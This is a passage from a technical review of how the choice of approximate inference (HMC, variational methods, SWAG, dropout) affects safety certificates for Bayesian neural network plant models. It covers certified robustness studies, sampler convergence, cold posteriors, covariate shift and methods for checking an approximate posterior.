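$$p(y\mid x,w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{worst}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

The posterior then moves towards weights for which interval arithmetic gives tight bounds. With SWAG, certified accuracy rose to about 75% on the digits for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for much smaller changes of 1/255. The CIFAR-10 experiments used only SWAG, VOGN and NoisyAdam, because some of the other methods could not train a reasonably accurate network on that dataset.

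Changing the weight $\lambda$ had about as large an effect as one would expect from changing the inference method. For Bayes by Backprop on the digits, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The inference method stayed the same, but changing $\lambda$ changes the likelihood, so each value of $\lambda$ has its own exact posterior.

Wicker and colleagues also give a version of this likelihood for regression, which one could in principle use for a dynamics model. Using it to aid verification there would carry a risk, because the extra term favours networks whose output changes little when the input does. This is usually what an engineer wants from a classifier, since a slightly altered digit is still the same digit. For a plant model, it means assuming that the plant responds weakly to its state and inputs, and any error in that assumption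 would carry over to the certificate.

### Advice for avoiding another aircraft

Wicker and colleagues (2023) also studied certified robustness, in a task a little closer to control. They trained 40 small BNNs to advise an aircraft how to turn when another one approaches. The networks are classifiers that imitate a table of correct advice, with five possible answers ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. They certified each answer separately and didn't simulate the flight that would result from following it.

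Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs into about 1.8 million cells and ran the full certification on the VOGN posteriors. In 74% of the cells, more than 98% of the posterior mass provably gave the right advice throughout the cell. In about 21% of the cells, less than 5% of the mass did, and about 6% of the cells were undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its answers were correct but not robust. Only 53% of the cells for strong left turns and 55% of those for strong right turns were certifiably safe. They suspect this is because the data contained fewer examples of these turns.

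The comparison with HMC used a coarser set of cells and bounded the average probability of the correct answer. On average, HMC had a higher certified lower bound than VOGN, whereas it had the lower one on the point mass with learned policies. The verifier's looseness is unlikely to explain this result, because the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was also larger for HMC (0.11, against 0.08 for VOGN). HMC's average upper bound must therefore have been higher too. A few results were very loose, with a gap of up to 0.72 for HMC but only about 0.16 for VOGN.

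But the comparison is seriously flawed as a test of inference methods because VOGN used a prior variance of 0.5 and HMC used 2.5, so they were approximating different exact posteriors. A wider prior permits larger weights, which can push a classifier's probabilities closer to 0 and 1. HMC's higher bound may come from its wider prior rather than a better approximation.

Computing a bound also took longer for VOGN, at 0.544 seconds on average, than for HMC, at 0.073 seconds, whose sampled networks need no boxes and no correction for overlaps. In a 2024 version of the work, Wicker and colleagues certified medical and driving images with over 16,000 input dimensions and again examined the effect of approximate inference. HMC needed considerably more samples there to reach a given bound, so its shorter time per network is a poor guide to how long a useful certificate takes.

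The 2024 version also certifies uncertainty, by proving that a classifier's predictions stay uncertain for every input near an unfamiliar one. Approximate posteriors that passed this test on random noise could still fail it on more structured unfamiliar images. Engineers should expect a similar problem with plant models, where a posterior that is suitably uncertain about very implausible states may still be overconfident in an ordinary-looking gap between two explored regions.

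### Is HMC inherently more robust?

Several of these papers attribute HMC's good results to its being closer to the exact posterior. They cite earlier experiments in which BNNs, especially those trained with HMC, withstood attacks on their inputs. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code of those experiments and found errors in the attacks. The code normalised the class probabilities twice, and its way of averaging gradients, combined with numerical overflow, often produced a gradient of zero. An attack that follows a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, so the classifier looks robust.

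Correcting the errors reduced the reported accuracy under attack from 97% to about 2% for HMC and from 94% to below 0.1% for mean-field variational inference. Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on the digits. Without an attack, every method was above 99% accurate. Under attack, accuracy was 0.57% for HMC, 0.52% for dropout, 0.64% for mean-field inference, 0.60% for function-space variational inference (a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs) and 1.10% for an ordinary network. The attacks could change each pixel three times as much as in the 2021 certification study, but the methods didn't differ clearly under smaller changes either.

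These corrections don't affect the certified bounds for the aircraft networks, because proving a bound involves no attack. But they remove the independent support for the idea that HMC's bounds are higher because the exact posterior is naturally robust. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine the attack results in the 2021 study, but that study had cited one of the flawed experiments as showing the same pattern.

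The four inference methods in Feng and colleagues' data gave models with the same accuracy but very different uncertainty. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal parts, let each model reject the images it was least certain about, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A model that rejects at random would score 50%. Under the strongest attack on the digits, HMC scored 60%, dropout 27%, mean-field inference 20% and the function-space method 18%. On pictures of clothing, HMC scored 41%, which is worse than chance but well above the others' 24% to 29%. The paper concludes that all the methods fail, which is fair if the goal is a working detector. But the gap between HMC and the others shows a difference between posteriors that matters for a plant certificate, which depends directly on the uncertainty.

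### Learned plant models without certificates

In model-based policy search, the BNN again models the plant, and the engineer uses it to improve the policy, as in the point-mass experiments, but usually without a proof of safety.

PILCO is a policy-search method that needs few trials and models the plant with a Gaussian process. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen (2016) replaced the Gaussian process with a dropout network and reported a lower total cost on the task. This changes the type of model along with the inference method, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Their criticism of PILCO is more useful here. PILCO treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, which makes it underestimate the uncertainty about later states. To avoid this, they sampled whole dynamics functions and kept each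 one for an entire simulated run.

The verifier in the point-mass experiments makes the same assumption when it redraws the weights at every step. Suppose the model has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 per step for a constant drift. With a fixed plant, the drift adds up, and the standard deviation of the position after ten steps is 1. If the model redraws the drift at every step, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation is 0.32. Redrawing therefore understates the standard deviation by a factor of about three. Even exact inference would not remove this error, which is as large as the difference between many of the inference methods.

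In *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg and colleagues (2016) trained dynamics models by minimising an $\alpha$-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the objective of variational inference as a limiting case. They reported that $\alpha = 0.5$ usually gave better results than variational inference. Their networks also have a random input, which lets the model predict two separate outcomes from the same state and action. This matters for safety if, for example, a vehicle could either grip or slide, because a single Gaussian centred between the two outcomes describes neither.

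Good policy performance does not show that a safety certificate is valid. An optimiser can find a good policy if the model ranks policies correctly, even if the model is far too confident about all of them. A certificate of 0.95 is valid only if that probability is accurate.

### What carries over to a certificate for the plant

The four studies that measured or certified safety or robustness all changed something besides the inference method:

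| Study | What the BNN computes | Methods | Other differences between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues | Steering from a camera image | Dropout, variational inference, HMC | Dropout in three layers, weight distributions in four for the others |
| Cardelli and colleagues | Class of an image | Dropout, variational inference, HMC | Dropout rate chosen by accuracy on the test set |
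| Wicker and colleagues, 2021 | Class of an image | SWAG, NoisyAdam, VOGN, Bayes by Backprop, HMC | Prior scale of 10 or 20 for the variational methods and 500 for HMC on the digits; none for SWAG |
| Wicker and colleagues, 2023 | Turn advice for an aircraft | VOGN, HMC | Prior variance of 0.5 for VOGN and 2.5 for HMC |

The HMC runs were also short. The published settings for digit classification in the 2021 study amount to fewer than 700 gradient evaluations, a tiny fraction of the number Yao and colleagues used for their reference runs.

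The posterior mass on well-behaved networks depends strongly on the inference method, even when accuracy doesn't, and this finding does carry over to plant models. The verifier for a plant model uses that mass at every step, so there is no reason to expect it to be less sensitive to the inference method. If anything, it should be more sensitive, because a classifier only has to rank the correct class first, while a plant model has to put the next state in the right cell and its errors compound.

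The best inference method varies from task to task. Variational inference did best on the roundabout, HMC on the traffic signs and the aircraft advice, and SWAG on the point mass with learned policies. A wide posterior helps or hurts depending on the task, the prior and the decision rule, so results on a classifier don't show which method will give the higher certificate for a plant, or which certificate will hold.

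Neither these studies nor the point-mass experiment used a Laplace posterior, so their results don't show how a certificate would respond to the full, Kronecker or last-layer forms. The sampling procedure of Cardelli and colleagues would be an easy way to start testing this, since it needs only draws from the posterior and a verifier for ordinary networks. It would give an estimate with a known error rather than a proof, but it would work the same way for a Laplace posterior, a mean-field Gaussian and a list of HMC samples.

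## Would the exact posterior make a certificate trustworthy?

Most of the comparisons so far used HMC as the reference because it should come closest to the exact posterior. There is a good mathematical argument that an engineer with enough computing time could run HMC for longer and trust the resulting certificate, provided that the sampler delivers the exact posterior and that the prior and likelihood describe the plant correctly.

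### What exactness guarantees

Imagine many separate projects. In each one, the plant's true weights are a random draw from the prior, the data set $D$ follows the assumed likelihood, and the engineer chooses a policy using only $D$. Let $A$ be the event that the closed loop reaches its goal safely, and let $C(D)=\Pr(A\mid D)$ be the exact posterior probability of this event. Since $D$ determines $C$, the law of total probability gives

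$$\Pr(A\mid C=c) = \mathbb E\big[\Pr(A\mid D)\,\big|\,C=c\big] = \mathbb E[C\mid C=c] = c.$$

So among all projects whose exact posterior safety probability is 0.9, nine in ten succeed. A lower bound has a weaker form of this property. If $K(D)\le C(D)$ for every data set, at least a fraction $k$ of the projects with $K=k$ succeed. The derivation assumes the weights stay fixed for the whole run, so it doesn't directly cover a verifier that redraws them at every step.

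Optimising the policy does not make the certificate less trustworthy here. $C(D)$ is already the chosen policy's probability of success given all the data used to choose it, so the posterior contains no error for the optimiser to exploit.

The argument fails once $q$ replaces $p$. If $C_q(D)$ is the safety probability under $q$, the same calculation gives

$$\Pr(A\mid C_q=c) = \mathbb E[C(D)\mid C_q=c],$$

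which can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose that $q$ gives a probability of 0.97 for two equally common types of data set. When the data have no gap, the exact posterior agrees. When they do have one, the exact probability is 0.6. Only 78.5% of these projects succeed, so failures are about seven times as common as the engineer expects.

Calibration of this sort is also a fairly weak property, because an engineer who ignored the data and quoted the prior probability of success for every project would be calibrated too.

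### Has the sampler converged?

HMC reaches the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many samples. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the standard checks for a finite run. The effective sample size estimates how many independent samples would give the same precision as a correlated chain. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variance within each chain with the variance between chains, and is close to 1 if the chains agree. If two chains each have a variance of 1 but their means are 2 apart, the pooled samples have a variance of 2, which shows that at least one chain has not sampled the whole posterior.

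Chains can also agree because they have all missed the same region of the posterior. Suppose 10% of the posterior mass lies in an isolated region of weights that lead to a collision, and each chain has a 10% chance of starting there and never leaves the region where it starts. The probability that three chains all miss the dangerous region is 0.73. In that case $\hat R$ is 1 and every sampled network is safe, although only 90% of the posterior mass is on safe networks.

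Conversely, chains can disagree about the weights but agree on the predictions. For example, two chains may settle in copies of the same solution that differ only in the order of the hidden units. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonably good diagnostics for the outputs and weaker ones for the weights. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics made no appreciable difference to the predictions. Missing equivalent copies is harmless, but fitting one distribution across several of them can distort the predictions. Ober fitted a single Gaussian to the posterior of a small model with symmetries, and the Gaussian's predictions were clearly wrong when it put much of its mass on weights that are improbable under the exact posterior.

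Sommer and Rügamer (2026) warn in *Position* that checking convergence from the outputs alone can favour chains that are misleadingly alike, and they consider good convergence checks for BNNs an unsolved problem.

Even a converged chain leaves Monte Carlo error. By the Chernoff bound, 500 independent draws estimate the share of safe networks to within about 0.06 with 95% confidence, and 50 draws to within about 0.19. A list of 500 HMC samples may be equivalent to only 50 independent draws. In their paper on MILE, Sommer and colleagues say that earlier work with the No-U-Turn Sampler reported effective sample sizes of around 10% of the draws. If correlations decay geometrically, a correlation of 0.82 between neighbouring samples is enough to reduce the effective sample size that much.

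Correlated samples therefore greatly worsen the compounding of errors in a closed loop. Even if all of 50 independent draws pass the safety check, the true pass rate could be as low as 0.942 at 95% confidence, which compounds to 0.05 over 50 steps. A certificate close to 1 depends on a tail probability, and Sommer and Rügamer note that estimating tail probabilities accurately takes more samples, and possibly different ones, than estimating an average prediction.

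### The large HMC study of 2021

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on networks of practical size to see how well methods that need less computation match it. They used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier and a classifier of film reviews. They made each trajectory $\pi/2$ times as long as the prior's standard deviation, which would give independent samples from a Gaussian that is equally wide in all directions. For the image classifier, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

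The value of $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the images and 98% on the reviews. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over weights while making similar predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but they acknowledge that most of the posterior mass could still lie in a region that no chain found.

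They then compared other methods' predictions with HMC's, on ordinary test images and on versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes. Agreement is the share of images for which both methods pick the same class. Distance is the total variation distance between the predicted class probabilities, averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Agreement, ordinary | Distance, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
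|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC with cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

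Mean-field inference was the worst of the Bayesian methods, and an ensemble, which many people don't regard as Bayesian, came closer to HMC. Both made more confident predictions than HMC. The comparison doesn't include dropout or Laplace approximations.

The first row is the strongest reason for caution about using HMC as a reference for certificates. One chain differed from the other two by more than half as much as mean-field inference differed from HMC. If two dynamics models had predictive distributions 0.074 apart at every step, the bound derived earlier would allow their reach-avoid probabilities to differ by as much as 0.98 over 50 steps. The real difference might be small, because the bound is loose and the models compared here are classifiers, not dynamics models, but similar average predictions don't guarantee similar certificates.

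### Sampling in 2025 and 2026

Sampling has become much faster since then. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate it, say that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In a small regression problem, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictive score of a single chain.

Sommer and colleagues (2026) ran their small-batch sampling method on two image classifiers, with 11 million and 22 million weights. To keep the chain stable, they reject any step whose energy error is unusually large compared with recent ones. This takes less computation than HMC's accept-or-reject test, which it replaces, but they acknowledge that some bias remains, so the sampler isn't exact. On three small regression problems, the method nearly matched the predictive scores of full-data sampling when both made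 the same number of passes through the data.

But these are scores for predictions on held-out data, and the cubic task of Yao and colleagues showed that a posterior can score well while being far too narrow. For the large networks, there is no exact posterior to compare with. *From Global to Local* (2025) says that existing convergence guarantees for small-batch samplers often don't apply to the loss surfaces of neural networks, and recommends studying how well samplers explore the region around one solution instead. A certificate based on such local samples would not account for any other explanation of the data.

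Sommer and Rügamer concede that sampling remains an approximation for large BNNs, because nobody can guarantee convergence on a realistic budget. HMC is still the usual benchmark. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for instance, uses it to judge variational inference and ensembles. Feng and colleagues put HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. The point-mass model has 554, so computing power shouldn't prevent a good reference run there.

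### Does the exact posterior describe the plant?

Even with a perfect sampler, the posterior depends on the prior. If the data in the two-weight example determine $w_1-w_2$ but contain no information about $w_1+w_2$, the variance of the prediction at $(1,1)$ is $2\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles the standard deviation of the prediction. In the corridor example, doubling the prediction's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the ten-step probability from 0.999 to 0.63. Two engineers with different but defensible priors could get these two probabilities from exact inference on the same data.

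The large HMC study found that predictive performance hardly depended on the scale of the prior. Izmailov and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so larger weights eventually stop mattering. A predicted position or velocity has no such limits, so this finding probably doesn't apply to dynamics models.

The noise model matters just as much. Wicker and colleagues model the noise as independent from step to step. If a sensor error persists for ten steps, ten transitions contain only about as much information as one. The exact posterior under the independence assumption is then too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, which is as large as the difference between SWAG and HMC in the point-mass experiment.

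The plant may also have a state that the model leaves out, such as tyre temperature, and this can make the model's failure probability too low or too high. Suppose a vehicle has cold tyres in a tenth of its runs and slips at every step of those runs. A model without temperature will treat slips as independent events with probability 0.1 at each step. If three slips in a row cause a crash, the model's crash probability over ten steps is about 0.7%, but the true one is 10%. If a single slip is enough, the model's crash probability is 65%, and the true one is still 10%.

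More data may not help when the model is misspecified. Suppose a gust of wind always pushes a vehicle by 1 metre, to the left or right with equal probability, and the model assumes a constant push plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. After 100 transitions, the exact posterior for the push is centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the corridor allows a deviation of half a metre, the model gives a success probability of almost 1, but the vehicle always ends up outside. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Masegosa and others on this type of failure, in which the posterior contracts although the model class contains no reasonable solution.

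### When averaging does worse than one network

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues study a failure under covariate shift that happens because the posterior doesn't contract. Covariate shift means that the inputs in use have a different distribution from the training inputs, while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. On ordinary images, their HMC image classifier was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained to find the peak of the posterior. On heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44% and the single network's was 69%.

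Izmailov and colleagues begin their explanation with pixels that are black in every training image. The weights attached to such a pixel have no effect on the likelihood, so under an independent prior the exact posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If the pixel lights up in a test image, each sampled network multiplies its value by random weights drawn from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, so the resulting single network ignores the pixel. They also prove that the same happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. For Gaussian priors, the first-layer weights keep their prior distribution in the direction that the equation rules out.

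Feedback control routinely produces such equations. Under a linear policy, the action is a fixed linear function of the state, so every recorded transition satisfies the same equations. The point-mass model has six inputs, four for the state and two for the forces, so data from one linear policy would leave two input directions completely unexplored. Any new policy that applies a different force in the same state moves the inputs in those directions. Improving the policy therefore causes covariate shift even if the vehicle visits the same states as before, and the new actions will normally lead to new states too. Random actions in the training data or a nonlinear policy would keep the equations from holding exactly, but there may still be very little data in those directions.

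This makes exact inference look worse than a point estimate, but control differs from image classification because the force on a vehicle strongly affects its motion, while a corner pixel is irrelevant to what a picture shows. Suppose a plant obeys $x'=x+u$, all the data come from the policy $u=-0.5x$, and the engineer fits $x'=ax+bu$ with standard Gaussian priors. The data determine only that $a-0.5b=0.5$. The most probable solution is $a=0.4$, $b=-0.2$, so the estimated effect of the force has the wrong sign.

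The engineer now considers a stronger policy, $u=-2.5x$. The point estimate predicts $x'=0.9x$, so the deviation should shrink at every step. The vehicle actually follows $x'=-1.5x$ and swings further out each time. The exact posterior gives a probability of 0.38 that the deviation shrinks, which fairly reflects how little information the data contain. A narrow distribution around the point estimate would give a probability close to 1.

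Izmailov and colleagues argue that SWAG, dropout and ensembles do better under covariate shift because they are close to the point estimate. They also propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This prior improved accuracy on most of the corrupted images. In the example above, though, it would pull the model towards the point estimate and raise the certificate of a policy that fails.

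Averaging over the exact posterior isn't automatically cautious either. In the linear example, the average prediction equals the point estimate's, and only the spread differs. In a ReLU network, the average changes too. If the inputs move by $\delta$ either way along an unexplored direction, a unit whose input would otherwise be zero has an average output of about $0.4\alpha|\delta|$. This can push the predicted state towards the goal or away from it, so the certificate can be too high or too low.

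### The dispute over cold posteriors

Some researchers have questioned whether the exact posterior is the right target at all. A tempered posterior raises the product of likelihood and prior to a power:

$$p_T(w\mid D) \propto \big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

The tempered posterior is the exact posterior at $T=1$ and becomes more concentrated, or "cold", at lower temperatures. According to Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that BNNs need a cold posterior to predict well and that at $T=1$ they do worse than a single ordinary network. One proposed explanation was that the usual Gaussian priors are poor.

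Izmailov and colleagues replied that the effect is largely due to data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. When they ran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. They consider cooling reasonable with augmentation, since the altered copies act like additional data. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) largely agree, and add the choice of likelihood in classification as a cause.

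Cooling still seems to help in some cases of covariate shift. In the 2021 HMC study, it made predictions considerably more robust to image noise. In the later experiments on covariate shift, cooling to $T=0.01$ improved results for some types of noise, worsened them for some other corruptions, and made little difference on average.

For a dynamics model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, raising the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$ has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the noise variance and the prior variance by $T$. A cold posterior, with $T < 1$, is therefore the exact posterior of a different model with less noise and a narrower prior. This can be an improvement if the engineer assumed too much noise, but it would be clearer to correct the noise variance directly. Cooling can also compensate for data augmentation, but this doesn't apply to an engineer who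 fits the raw transitions.

Cooling the posterior can change a certificate substantially. In the wide corridor model, cooling to $T=0.1$ makes the posterior about as narrow as that of the narrow model, which raises the ten-step probability from 0.63 to about 0.999. Higher accuracy on a test set would be a poor justification for such a change.

### A degree of belief or a frequency?

One can read a posterior probability of 0.9 as a degree of belief. Someone who accepts the prior and the likelihood should then be willing to bet on the policy at odds of nine to one. Anyone whose odds break the rules of probability can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This reading makes sense for a plant that will exist only once, and it is useful for decisions such as whether to collect more data before a test run. But the probability is only as good as the prior, and a single failure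 can't refute it.

A certificate is only a lower bound on the degree of belief that the policy won't fail, so a certificate of 0.4 doesn't imply a 0.6 degree of belief that it will.

A regulator will usually want to know how often certified systems fail. The calibration argument connects this frequency to the degree of belief if the prior matches the population of plants that engineers apply the method to. A standard Gaussian over 554 weights is convenient but doesn't describe any known population of vehicles.

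If a manufacturer builds 1,000 identical vehicles from one design, they all share the same unknown dynamics, so a posterior probability of 0.9 might mean a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. The 90% success rate would appear only across many different designs.

With enough independent designs, one could test directly how often certified policies succeed. If 100 policies each have a certificate of 0.9, at least 90 should succeed on average, with a standard error of about 3. If only 75 succeeded, this would be strong evidence that the prior, the likelihood or the inference was wrong. The point-mass experiments can't provide such evidence, however well the sampler worked, because every certificate concerns the same simulated plant.

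## How can a certificate be checked or protected against a poor posterior?

An engineer can test the posterior, weaken the certificate until it tolerates some error, or look for a guarantee that depends less on $q$. With a single plant, she can't measure how often certified policies succeed across many designs. Researchers developed most of these remedies for other problems and have published little or no evidence of how they work on a BNN plant model. The figures below for the corridor, the two-weight model and the point mass are therefore calculations, not experimental results.

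### Certify one policy under several posteriors

The simplest check is to fix the policy, fit several posteriors to the same transitions, certify the policy under each and report all the certificates. If the engineer needs a single number, she can take the minimum, which is valid for the plant if at least one of the certificates is valid.

The minimum fails if every certificate is too high, which can easily happen when the posteriors share an error. For example, mean-field inference, dropout and a diagonal Laplace approximation all represent uncertainty poorly between two explored regions in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so certifying under all three gives little more protection there than certifying under one. Including a long HMC run and a wider prior would be more informative, but the models can still all be wrong if they assume the same wrong noise.

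Some of the spread may come from the verifier, so the engineer should also simulate the policy under each posterior. Simulation takes far less time than certification, so an engineer short of time could simulate the policy under ten posteriors and certify it only under the worst.

### Compare q with the exact posterior at sampled weights

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, test a variational posterior without computing the evidence $p(D)$.

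1. Draw many weight vectors $w_s$ from $q$.
2. Compute the importance ratios $r_s = p(D\mid w_s)\,p(w_s)/q(w_s)$.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest ratios and report its shape parameter $\hat k$.

If $q$ were exact, every ratio would equal $p(D)$. A large $\hat k$ means a few samples have very large ratios, because $q$ gives far too little mass to their part of the weight space. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues consider $q$ good if $\hat k$ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above that. Below 0.7, they also recommend reweighting the samples with the smoothed ratios. A verifier that works with lists of networks could use these sample weights as the networks' probabilities.

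When $q$ and the exact posterior are Gaussians with the same mean and $q$ is too narrow in some direction, the theoretical value that $\hat k$ estimates is

$$k = 1 - \min_{\text{directions}} \frac{\text{variance under } q}{\text{variance under } p}.$$

For the mean-field posterior in the two-weight example, $k$ is $1-0.1 = 0.9$, so the test correctly rejects it. But the threshold of 0.7 is quite lenient for a safety certificate. A posterior with 30% of the correct variance has a $k$ of 0.7, and its standard deviation is 55% of the correct one. In the corridor, if all the predictive spread came from the weights, this error would raise the ten-step probability from 0.63 to 0.997. An engineer who passes the test at 0.7 and doesn't reweight the samples could therefore still have an error this large in the certificate.

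The test takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the data per sampled network. However, it doesn't work for dropout, whose distribution has no density, and it becomes less reliable as the number of weights grows. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, a 2024 paper on supernova distances, did not find $\hat k$ effective for judging its fits. The test also can't detect an isolated region of dangerous weights that $q$ misses, because all the samples come from $q$.

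*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which introduced the method, also suggests computing $\hat k$ for the ratios multiplied by the quantity of interest. For a certificate, that quantity could be an indicator of whether the sampled network sends a cell to an unsafe state.

### Run the inference method on simulated plants

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests an inference method on simulated data for which the engineer knows the true weights. She draws weights from the prior, simulates next states for the recorded states and actions, fits $q$ to the simulated data, and records where the true value of some quantity ranks among samples from $q$. If inference is exact, the ranks should be uniform over many repetitions. If $q$ is too narrow, too many true values rank at or near the top or bottom of the samples.

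For a plant model, a sensible quantity to check is the predicted next position at a state that the policy will visit. Individual weights are a poor choice because hidden units can swap places. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) also recommends the log-likelihood of the data, because quantities that involve only the parameters can't expose a method that ignores the data and returns the prior.

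Averaging over the prior can hide errors. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that a method's errors may cancel if it is too high for some parameters and too low for others, or may occur only in a region too small to affect the average. A standard Gaussian prior over 554 weights also produces many plants that look nothing like a vehicle. Their variant of SBC therefore starts from the real data. It draws weights from $q$, simulates a second data set, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the original draw in the new posterior. In a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, the variant found a calibration problem that ordinary SBC missed even with many repetitions.

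One might worry that an overconfident $q$ would pass a test that starts from its own samples, but the two-weight example shows why this is unlikely. Suppose the simulated data set has the same inputs and size as the real one, and the prior is weak. At the unfamiliar input $(1,1)$, the draw differs from the new mean with variance

$$\tfrac14\left(0.38\,s^2 + 3.8\,s^2\right) \approx 1.05\,s^2,$$

where $0.38\,s^2$ comes from the draw and $3.8\,s^2$ from the simulated noise. Mean-field inference on the combined data reports a variance of only $0.19\,s^2$. The typical error is thus 2.3 times as large as $q$ predicts, and a few dozen repetitions would be enough to notice.

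Simulation-based calibration requires refitting the model to every simulated data set, and *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes it as typically computationally intensive. A hundred repetitions are feasible for mean-field inference on a network of 554 weights, but with HMC runs of 5 million gradient evaluations each, they would take 500 million. The test also assumes that the prior and likelihood are right, so it provides no information about the model gap.

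If the test fails, one can try to correct $q$. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) widen the approximate posterior of a single quantity around its mean. They divide each simulated error by $q$'s standard deviation and use the standard deviation of these ratios as the widening factor. In a test with one Gaussian parameter, they deliberately made the posterior three times too narrow and recovered a factor of 3.08. The corrected intervals are calibrated only on average over the prior.

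A verifier needs a joint distribution over all the weights, and correcting each weight separately doesn't provide a good one. In the two-weight example, the method would widen each weight's distribution by a factor of 2.3, giving both weights the correct variance $s^2$. The prediction would then have variance $2\,s^2$ at both inputs, instead of the correct $3.8\,s^2$ at the unfamiliar input and $0.2\,s^2$ at the familiar one. Every weight would pass the calibration test, but the prediction would still be too certain at the unfamiliar input, and its variance at the familiar input would now be ten times too large.

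### Bound the error of the approximation

*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) goes further and computes upper bounds on the error. It first shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee accurate means or variances. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ can be below 0.12 while the variances of $q$ and $p$ differ by an arbitrarily large factor, and below 0.9 while their means are arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations apart.

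They therefore bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the mass of $q$ must move to turn it into $p$. If the quadratic version of this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so do the standard deviations of each weight. To calculate the bound, they combine the ELBO with the CUBO, an upper bound on the log evidence. The closer the two are, the less $q$ can differ from $p$. They then use the moments of $q$ to convert this gap into a distance in the units of the weights.

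The bounds were tested on a regression with two coefficients and 25 data points. The exact posterior has an overall scale of 0.93, in the same units as the distance bound and the covariance error.

| Approximation | $\hat k$ | Bound on Wasserstein distance | Actual covariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, maximising the ELBO | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
| Mean-field, minimising the CUBO | 0.34 | 8.4 | 0.72 |
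| With correlations, maximising the ELBO | −0.93 | 0.39 | Below 0.1 |

The middle row shows a poor posterior that passes the $\hat k$ test. Reweighting its samples reduced the covariance error to 0.11, so $\hat k$ correctly indicated that the samples were suitable for reweighting, but it did not detect the problem with using $q$ directly. The distance bound did detect it, but even for the very accurate posterior in the last row the bound was 0.39, almost half the scale of the posterior.

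A certificate would need much tighter bounds. Suppose the network's prediction moves by at most $L$ when the weights move by 1, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Two Gaussians with this standard deviation and means $m$ apart have a total variation distance of at most $0.4\,m/\sigma$, so the predictive distributions under $q$ and $p$ differ by at most $0.4\,L\varepsilon/\sigma$. To keep the reach-avoid probability within 0.1 over 50 steps, this bound must be at most $0.1/50 = 0.002$ per step. With $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, that requires $\varepsilon \le 0.0005$.

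This distance can also be large even when the predictions under $q$ are perfect, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. The largest experiment in Huggins and colleagues' work uses a hierarchical model with ten parameters, so these bounds are currently more useful for rejecting a posterior in a small model than for protecting a certificate.

### Recalibrate the one-step predictions

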